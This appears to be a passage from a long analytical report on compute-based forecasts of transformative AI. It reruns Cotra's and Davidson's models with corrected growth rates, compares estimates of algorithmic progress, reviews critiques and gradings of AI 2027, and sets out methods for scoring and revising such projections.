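Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates it at about sixfold a year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models of up to 10^19 FLOP using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 44 times, or 1.9-fold a year. Even this lowest estimate is well above Cotra's 1.3-fold, so her input was almost certainly too low, but nobody knows by how much.

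### Rerunning the models with the observed growth

The simplified version of Cotra's model has a threshold of 10^35 FLOP, which left a gap of 12 orders of magnitude to close from 2020. It shows how each correction moves the date.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute, yearly growth | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 2.5-fold | 2050 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 5.6-fold | 2036 |
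| Only physical computation corrected | 4.8-fold | 2038 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. In this version, that correction removes 14 of the 18 years. The table somewhat exaggerates her error in physical computation because it applies her slower rates from 2025 to the whole period. It also assumes the observed growth continues until 2032. Spending that grows 2.6-fold a year for 12 years rises almost 100,000-fold. Cotra guessed the largest unpublished training run of 2020 cost $2 million to $8 million, so a single run in 2032 would cost $190 billion to $760 billion. Crox expects growth to slow after about 2030 for this reason.

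For Davidson's model, Crox made two changes and reported the effect of each. One replaces the growth rates with Epoch AI's. The other uses a new estimate of how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could automate. The table gives the date at which the model expects AI to be able to do all economic tasks. (The original date is 2040 and not 2043 because it comes from the online version's best-guess settings.)

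| | Original growth rates | Epoch AI's growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate of automation | 2040 | late 2034 |
| New estimate of automation | 2032 | late 2028 |

Changing the growth rates moves the date by about five years if Crox does it first and by about three if he does it second. Changing the estimate of automation moves it by eight years if he does it first and by six if he does it second. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but with those numbers alone the model gives late 2034. Crox's 2030 is an average over three scenarios, all of which also use new estimates of automation. AI could do every task by the end of 2026 in the most aggressive scenario and around 2035 in the most conservative.

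Faster growth has less effect in Davidson's model than in the simplified version of Cotra's, probably in part because Davidson limits training to 10 percent of the world's computing. Developers reach that limit around 2029 in the original settings, and sooner if growth is faster at the start. After that, physical computation grows by only about 25 percent a year.

Only the move from 2040 to late 2034 is an input-corrected comparison. The new automation estimate changes the compute threshold, which is part of the model's structure. Crox estimated that systems such as OpenAI's o1 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks (range 1 to 10 percent) and that developers had trained them with about 10^27 effective FLOP. He kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1 percent to full automation takes six more orders of magnitude. Full automation then needs 2 × 10^32 FLOP, one five-thousandth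 of Davidson's 10^36.

Crox says the 2.5 percent figure is hard to base on data. His best evidence came from METR, whose tests in late 2024 found that leading systems did about as well on research engineering tasks as human experts given four hours. But people improved much more than AI with more time, and a test score doesn't show what share of a researcher's job a system can do. The evidence for the larger of the two changes to the date is therefore weaker than the evidence for the smaller one.

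### The threshold is still mostly untested

Developers have tested the lowest part of Cotra's distribution. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would have needed about 7 × 10^28 with 2020 algorithms, if algorithms improved threefold a year. That is more than the median of the lifetime anchor, 10^28, and no such model has transformed the economy. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, it would have needed 5 × 10^30, close to the median of the short-horizon anchor. But Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 percent and the short-horizon anchor 20 percent. Even then, the absence of transformative AI rules out at most about 15 percent of her distribution, and it does not show whether the threshold is nearer to 10^32 or 10^38.

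Some evidence also bears on the bottom of Davidson's range. In his original settings, AI can't automate any tasks in the wider economy until training reaches about 10^30 FLOP, although research tasks require somewhat less. If Crox is right that systems trained with 10^27 FLOP could already do a few percent of AI research, Davidson's range starts too high.

A curve that starts too high doesn't necessarily end too high. Crox moved the whole curve down and kept its length, but one could instead lower only the start and leave full automation at 10^36. The early tasks would then be easier than Davidson thought, and the rest would be spread over about nine orders of magnitude. Data on the first few percent of tasks can't show which version is right, and most of the difference between 2034 and 2028 depends on that. World3's scenarios have a similar problem, since they fit the same period of growth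 and differ mainly in what follows.

The shape of Davidson's curve creates a separate flaw, which no correction to the growth rates would reveal. He chose the compute requirement for full automation and the gap between 20 and 100 percent, and the code calculates the requirements for all other levels with a fixed formula. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP but still thinks that 20 percent automation needs 10^32. The formula then stretches the curve in both directions, so the requirement for 5 percent falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, a factor of 12. AI reaches 6 percent automation about two and a half years earlier. Investment surges at that point in the model, so a higher requirement for the hardest tasks brings the surge forward.

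### How the critics did

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, an early response, noted that Cotra's thresholds span more than 20 orders of magnitude and that she had spent most of her time on them and relatively little on the other inputs. It expressed doubt that her arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. The criticism of how she divided her time was justified, because an input she had neglected turned out to be badly wrong, and she could have checked it. More work on the thresholds might have improved them, but six years later there would still be little data to show that it had.

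The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model was mostly a restatement of Moore's law, because if computation keeps getting cheaper, any threshold eventually becomes affordable. So far this looks wrong, because cheaper computation accounted for almost a third of the growth in effective compute on Cotra's assumptions, and only about an eighth of the actual growth if hardware improved by 35 percent a year. In an aside, nostalgebraist also complained that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. That forecast was the model's worst input, though nostalgebraist offered no better estimate.

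Of these critics, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closest to saying what would go wrong and in which direction, though he had two more years of data than Cotra. He expected faster algorithmic progress than she had, and he thought her model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for price and algorithms as fixed numbers. In the simplified model, replacing 1.3-fold algorithmic progress with the 1.7-fold trend in the image-classifier study moves the date from about 2050 to 2044, and using threefold moves it to 2036. A range for this one input would have added well over a decade of uncertainty, mostly toward earlier dates.

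The best-known criticism, Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), rejected the whole method. It stages imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters who based their dates on comparisons with the brain, starting with Moravec in 1988. Yudkowsky thought such comparisons were almost no help in predicting when AI would arrive. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that no one could express as a steady gain in efficiency, much as no amount of money would have bought an aeroplane in 1900. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

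Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for the direction but not for the reason, since progress has come mainly from the approach Cotra assumed. The main exception is models that use more computation while answering, which arrived around 2024 and improved performance on long tasks. Alexander thinks this change was too small to be the kind of break Yudkowsky meant. But Yudkowsky argued that AI would come early if either the existing approach or a new one succeeded quickly, so he didn't need to know which one would.

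His dates are harder to score because he gave few. Astral Codex Ten mentions even odds on 2030, offered half-seriously, while Cotra's report gave a 10 percent chance by 2031. If we treat these as forecasts of the same event, their logarithmic scores will be:

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by about 2030 | −0.69 | −2.30 |
| No transformative AI by then | −0.69 | −0.11 |

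Yudkowsky has the better expected score if the chance is above 27 percent. Many forecasters now think it is, but the outcome is not yet known.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had found in the report, but defended it as useful for setting limits on when transformative AI is likely. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he added that the report describes itself in the same way, and that it gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

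As an estimate of the latest likely date for transformative AI, the report has done well. In 2020 many people thought such AI would not come this century, and the report gave them a reasoned case that the necessary computation would probably be affordable by the 2050s. Growth since then has been faster than Cotra assumed, which strengthens that case. But this defence doesn't cover her 10 percent chance by 2031. Anyone who used that figure to decide how urgently to prepare would have been relying on the part of the distribution most affected by the error about algorithmic progress. She also gave 2050 as her own median, so it is fair to score it as a forecast.

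Cotra moved that median to 2040 in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. She attributed the change mainly to "thinking about things more" and discussing them, and less to events. She made about five changes that brought the date forward, but none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so her revision didn't correct the largest measured error. Alexander suspects her dates have become earlier since.

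The size of the revision raises the possibility that forecasters choose inputs to reach a date that sounds reasonable. Alexander came to doubt this in Cotra's case, because she had almost no other study of algorithmic progress to choose from. But she still had plenty of freedom in choosing the threshold and its weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, recalls going through her spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to what he thought correct, and getting a median of about 2030. He says that working with the model changed his intuitions, and that intuition is still central to how he uses such models.

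## Building a compute-based projection

A modeller starting now has six years of data on spending, chips and algorithms that Cotra lacked, and can learn from the mistakes of demographers and energy agencies. The work goes in this order:

1. Name the milestone and say how an observer would recognise it. A mismatch between air and sea temperatures made climate models look slightly too warm, and differences in wording can matter far more for AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 under one definition of full automation and 2116 under another.
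2. Publish the inputs separately from the equations. Evaluators could tell Hansen's excess forcing from his model's excess sensitivity only because they knew what forcing he had assumed. Adjustments made by judgement belong on the list too. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave both his model's median date, late 2030, and his own, mid-2032, which allows for undiscovered errors and a shortage of training data.
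3. Change one input at a time, see which moves the date most, and spend the research time there. Cotra spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and it became her largest measured error.
4. Give each growth rate a distribution. Hobbhahn faulted Cotra for using fixed halving times. Where earlier forecasts of the same input exist, their errors are a good guide to the width.
5. Let errors be correlated where their causes are linked. The UN's range for world population was probably too wide because it assumed high fertility everywhere at once. AI models run the opposite risk, since a fall in investment would slow spending, hardware and research together.
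6. Add a simple rival. Keepin matched an expensive energy study with a hand calculator. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model, uses deliberately conservative assumptions, and gets a median of late 2032 for automating over 99 percent of AI research and development.
7. Run the model from an earlier year, hiding all later data. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in AI capability from September 2024 and slightly underestimated the following year. They had chosen a hard starting point, just before the first models that reason at length before answering. Farmer and Lafond checked thousands of forecasts of technology costs this way, so an AI modeller should also try several starting years.

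### A worked range

The simplified version of Cotra's model starts from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If the threshold is between 10^32 and 10^38 FLOP, the gap is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude. Suppose effective compute grows by 0.5 to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. The upper rate, 12.6-fold, is slightly above the highest estimate in Crox's update. The lower rate, 3.2-fold, would result if algorithms improved 1.9-fold a year and physical computation grew only 1.7-fold. The wait is the gap divided by the growth rate:

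shortest wait = 9 / 1.1 = 8.2 years

longest wait = 15 / 0.5 = 30 years

Holding one input at its midpoint while the other varies shows how much each contributes.

| What varies | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gap (growth stays at 0.8) | 11.3 years | 18.8 years | 7.5 years |
| Only growth (the gap stays at 12) | 10.9 years | 24.0 years | 13.1 years |
| Both | 8.2 years | 30.0 years | 21.8 years |

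The growth rate matters more than the threshold, even though it is uncertain by only a factor of four and the threshold is uncertain by a factor of a million. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate accounts for 61 percent of the spread.

If each input's range has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 80 percent interval for the wait is 10 to 25 years. The full range of 8 to 30 years then has about a 92 percent chance of containing the true value. But the two errors probably aren't independent, because spending growth slows near its limit, so a large gap tends to go with low average growth. With a correlation of −0.5, the 80 percent interval widens to between 9 and 28 years.

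The growth rate is the sum of growth in physical computation and in algorithmic efficiency. If each is uncertain by ±0.15, their sum reaches 0.5 or 1.1 only if both errors go in the same direction. Treating the errors as independent narrows the range to between 0.59 and 1.01, which reduces the longest time needed to close a gap of 12 from 24 years to 20.

Which input matters most can also change over time. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, developers have closed about 6.2 orders of magnitude of the gap, leaving 2.8 to 8.8. With the same range of future growth, the milestone would arrive between 2029 and 2044, and the gap would now account for 59 percent of the spread. Research on the threshold is therefore more useful than it was in 2020. But the 6.2 assumes that algorithms improved threefold a year. It would be 5.0 if they improved 1.9-fold and 8.0 if they improved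 sixfold.

### Algorithmic progress

Ascher found that a forecaster's core assumptions matter more than the method. In compute-based projections, the assumption about algorithmic progress is among the hardest to check because nobody observes that progress directly. Researchers usually measure how much AI has improved, estimate how much of that comes from extra computation, and attribute the rest to algorithms.

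Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to give each model a single capability score, C. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less computation. The central estimates are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give e^1.77, or about sixfold progress a year.

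The range around this figure runs from no improvement to 50-fold, mainly because k is so uncertain. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but not in method, and only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama. k was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. If Δb stays at 0.297, that difference alone raises the result from 4.4-fold to 11.9-fold. The estimates for the two families, which also use different values of Δb, are fourfold and 20-fold.

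The formula also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the components of a small model one at a time and measuring how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance. All the improvements together cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate savings. Including published estimates for parts the researchers couldn't test, the total was still under 100, whereas an earlier statistical estimate was that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

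They found that most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. Around 2017, developers began replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a low standard of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6. The product is about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for the earlier estimate. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the 352 considerably.

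If efficiency gains depend on scale, their measured growth rate also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a modern type of transformer that developers train with more compute each year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, while it stays about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by METR's task time horizons. It estimates 3.5-fold progress a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

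| Estimate | Progress per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | Small models trained with each year's published methods and data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Small experiments extended to the scale of 2023 |
| Epoch AI | 3-fold | The figure Crox used to update Davidson's model |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | Task time horizons |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | Scores on 38 benchmarks |

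The two lowest estimates come from small experiments on the main training run. The two highest come from tests of finished models, so they include later training and anything else that raises scores. For example, reasoning at length improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, according to an estimate that Gundlach's team cites. A benchmark study can count this as algorithmic progress even though part of the gain comes from extra computation when the model is used. If physical computation grows fourfold a year, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 13.6 years to close with the lowest estimate and 8.7 years with the highest.

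A modeller should take the growth rates for computation and algorithms from the same study where possible, because a study that overestimates one tends to underestimate the other. The errors then largely cancel in effective compute.

The appendix of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how scale-dependence could affect a projection. In its extreme example, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, raising A to 1,000 has no effect until T exceeds 100, so a sudden burst of good ideas would not raise capability until more chips were available. But the appendix also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If so, they might find other kinds of improvement when chips are scarce.

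The modeller also has to decide whose algorithms to count. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may keep its innovations secret and could then progress faster than the rest of the field.

### If growth in computing slows

Whitfill and colleagues connect algorithmic progress to computing directly. They assume that an AI's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. Under a standard economic model of research, algorithmic progress soon settles at a fixed multiple of growth in experimental compute:

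growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute

Here λ is how strongly research output responds to extra experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's computing, then

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

Halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because algorithmic progress also slows by half. Suppose physical computation now adds 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms add 0.5, and growth in physical computation then falls to 0.3. Closing a gap of 6 orders of magnitude would take 7.5 years if algorithms kept their pace, but 10.9 if their growth also halved.

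The model also implies that a slowdown delays distant milestones most. If growth continues at its current rate for two years and then halves, a milestone that was three years away takes four, and one that was six years away takes ten. Using OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that AI would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

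As a test, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, as the theory requires, but levelled off somewhat at the top. If that levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and a week-long time horizon at 50 percent success would come seven years late instead of two.

They also assume that the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of capability growth nearly doubled around April 2024, although their method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none. OpenAI projects that computing will grow at about its old rate until roughly 2028, so the predicted delays remain untested.

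The largest doubt is about research labour. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45 percent. But in their main model they deliberately assume that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more computing. A careful modeller would run one version with this assumption and one without it.

### When feedback loops decide the answer

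AI already helps with research, so leaving out feedback completely would probably make a projection too slow. The difficulty is that a small change in a feedback loop can produce a completely different future. In the research model above, if AI made research effort grow in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A, then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next and A becomes infinite in a finite time. If λ is smaller, progress gradually slows. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, slightly below the threshold of 1. Evidence that can't distinguish twofold from sixfold algorithmic progress is unlikely to show whether this ratio is 0.95 or 1.05.

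The AI Futures Project ran into a similar problem with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives in 2027. The scenario came with a model that estimated when AI could do all of a leading company's coding quickly and cheaply. In one version, which the forecasters gave 45 percent weight, the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

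4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who blogs as titotal, points out that the starting time horizon doesn't appear in this formula. When someone reduced the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 10 percent figure matters much more, but the original model included no uncertainty in it. At 5 percent the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 20 percent after 23 months.

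The past data don't determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both matched the data closely. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. When run backwards, the full model also implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than one of the forecasters believed.

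In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), the AI Futures Project accepted that the second problem came from a bug. Halfway through a typical simulation, AI was speeding up research by a factor of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this pushed the median date back by nine months. All the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, plus a few minor ones, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters also admitted that they would have found the bug if they had run the model backwards before publishing it.

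They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example. They also argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. That may be true, but projecting a date also requires knowing when the acceleration starts and how strong it is.

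Lifland's intuitions allow a wide range of projections. His estimates implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last when comparing hours with weeks, and 0.7 times as long when comparing weeks with years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a constant ratio of 0.93 gives an infinite horizon after 64 months, and a constant ratio of 0.7 gives one after 15 months.

titotal also thought the model had too many parts for so little data. The reply was that forecasters would otherwise have to allow for the missing parts by intuition, which is less transparent. The project's next model, the AI Futures Model, gives this argument some support. It added the computing needed for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, both of which restrain the feedback loop. Together with other changes, they moved the date for superhuman coding back by about five years, and the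 forecasters say that these improvements changed their views more than new data did. In the new model, improvements in AI's research judgement alone make progress accelerate in 38 percent of simulations, so the model no longer assumes the answer.

An extra feedback loop is therefore most useful when the modeller also includes what limits it, checks it against the past and publishes the projected date without it. Kokotajlo did something similar with the AI Futures Model. When he replaced its accelerating time horizon with steady exponential growth, his date for an Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034.

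## Judging an AI projection before its date arrives

Anyone who projects advanced AI for 2030 or 2040 also makes claims about the years in between. Spending has to grow and chips and algorithms have to improve at roughly the assumed rates, and AI has to reach certain test scores along the way. A scorer can check these claims early if the forecaster recorded enough detail at publication.

| What to score | Question | What the forecaster should record |
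|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Did spending, computing and algorithms grow as assumed? | Each starting value and growth rate, with its source |
| Intermediate milestones | Did AI reach the expected score by the expected month? | Dated values with ranges, and the version of the data series |
| Pace | How fast is progress compared with the projected path? | The whole path, and the weight of each indicator |
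| Revisions | Does one revision predict the next? | Probabilities for a few fixed dates, repeated in every edition |

A forecaster should name the version of the data that will be used to score the forecast, because the series change. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 AI models with a new set of tasks. Most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals, but a forecast of "ten hours by December" could still be right on one series and wrong on the other. The forecaster should also state any conditions on the forecast, and say in advance which observations would change the forecast date and by how much.

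### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project filled *AI 2027* with dated predictions, and two of its authors later marked them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expressed each result as a pace, which amounts to

pace = time the scenario allowed for the progress made / time it took

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. Growth that was projected to take about two months took six, so the actual pace was roughly a third of the projected one.

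Across all the measured quantities, progress ran at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, were far behind. The scenario predicted they would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing was mostly on pace, though Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, which dated from February 2025.

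Time horizons had two scores because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the underlying model. The first score is the right one for judging what the forecasters published, and the second is more informative about the model.

The total also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the second method worse. With data up to July 2026, they raised the 65 percent figure to about 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. They scored their own predictions, but they published a spreadsheet with every prediction and result, so others can repeat the calculation.

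In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, the transition would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from December 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. Both estimates assume a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing and staff to grow more slowly, and after adjusting for this they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

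### A wider check of forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI checked a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast the values of several measures at the end of 2025. The skill scores in the last column use "no change" as the baseline.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
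| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well but were less accurate about effects in the wider world. About half of the revenue error, on a logarithmic scale, came from bad starting data, a familiar problem in population projections, and the other half came from underestimating growth. The survey's revenue figure was partly from August 2024, and by the end of that year the true figure was about $6.4 billion.

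Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in several areas. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for AI autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The logarithmic scores of these forecasts add up to −2.15, slightly worse than the −2.08 for answering 50 percent each time, though three questions are too few to show much.

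People who expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Accurately predicting benchmark results one year ahead is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's date for outperforming workers is right.

### A speed-up that the model made unlikely

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own index of AI capability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as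 in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from these figures that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though earlier grading had put most quantities behind that scenario. Their August forecasts had given a less than 4 percent probability of a speed-up that large by November, even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

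Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why the figure is so large in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Algorithms are only one source of capability, so if training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If research depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises her rough estimate to ten times.

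A likelihood comparison turns the surprise into a score. Suppose a rival forecaster had given the same event a probability of 20 percent. The rival gave it at least five times the model's probability, an advantage of ln 5, or 1.61, on the logarithmic score. Anyone choosing between the two can update with

new odds on the rival = old odds × (rival's probability / model's probability)

Someone who trusted both equally should now favour the rival by 5 to 1. Someone who had trusted the model three times as much should favour the rival by 5 to 3. If the event hadn't happened, the odds would have shifted towards the model by a factor of only 1.2 (0.96/0.80), so it would take about nine such results to cancel the rival's gain.

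The fivefold gain depends on the speed-up being real, which is far from certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests that the cause was instead training models to reason at length. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it began doing this in 2024, and Anthropic's may have done the same a year later for the same reason.

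The comparison can allow for this doubt. Let k be how many times more likely METR's findings would be if the speed-up were real than if it were not. The rival's gain is then

(0.20k + 0.80) / (0.04k + 0.96)

The gain is only 1.6-fold if k is 5, but 2.7-fold if k is 20 and 4.2-fold if k is 100. The forecasters also chose the 1.7 threshold after seeing the estimate. A cleaner test would use an event fixed in advance, such as "a speed-up of at least 1.5 by the end of 2026".

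The rival in this example is invented, and real ones are hard to find. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz says METR's result didn't surprise him, but a scorer can't credit that unless he wrote down a probability beforehand.

### Honest updating or a recurring error?

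The model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 had a median date of August 2027 for a superhuman coder. The table shows the later editions. Its first three rows give each forecaster's median for an Automated Coder, and the last row gives the likely year for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone.

| Edition | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | A new model with more limits on feedback |
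| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and updated evidence |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, partly because new models had continued the fast trend. He also cut the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of his revision.

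The dates moved later once and then earlier three times. If both directions were equally likely, the last three revisions would all go the same way one time in four. This is therefore much weaker evidence of a flaw than the EIA's record on coal, where it cut its projection in 12 of 13 revisions.

A better test is to predict each new edition of a projection before it appears, once by assuming no revision and once by assuming the last revision will repeat. If the second method is more accurate over many editions, the forecaster is reacting too slowly. Assuming another increase would have worked well for years with the International Energy Agency's solar projections.

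For Kokotajlo's dates, the results are:

- In April 2026, the repeat rule expected another move of more than two years later, but the date moved about a year and a half earlier. "No revision" was closer.
- In August, the repeat rule expected a move of about 18 months earlier and the actual move was about 7. "No revision" was closer again.
- In November, the repeat rule expected a move of 7 months. His median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been the end of 2028, so it moved by at least a year, and the repeat rule was closer.

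Lifland's dates give the same result. So far the revisions look more like updating than like the energy agencies' pattern, though three comparisons are too few to settle the question. The cause of each revision also matters. METR's estimate was new in November, whereas part of the move away from 2027 came from fixing an avoidable bug.

The probability of a fixed event, such as an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, is better suited to this test than a median date. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give next time, so it should not drift on average. A median date should drift slightly later when there is no other news, because each month without an Automated Coder rules out the earliest dates.

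The November edition also shows how hard it is to repair a model after a surprise. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, and got a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These extrapolations probably deserve more weight, because the February date relies on the small fraction of runs that fit, and the model's structure may be at fault. The forecasters looked for structural faults but reached no strong conclusions.

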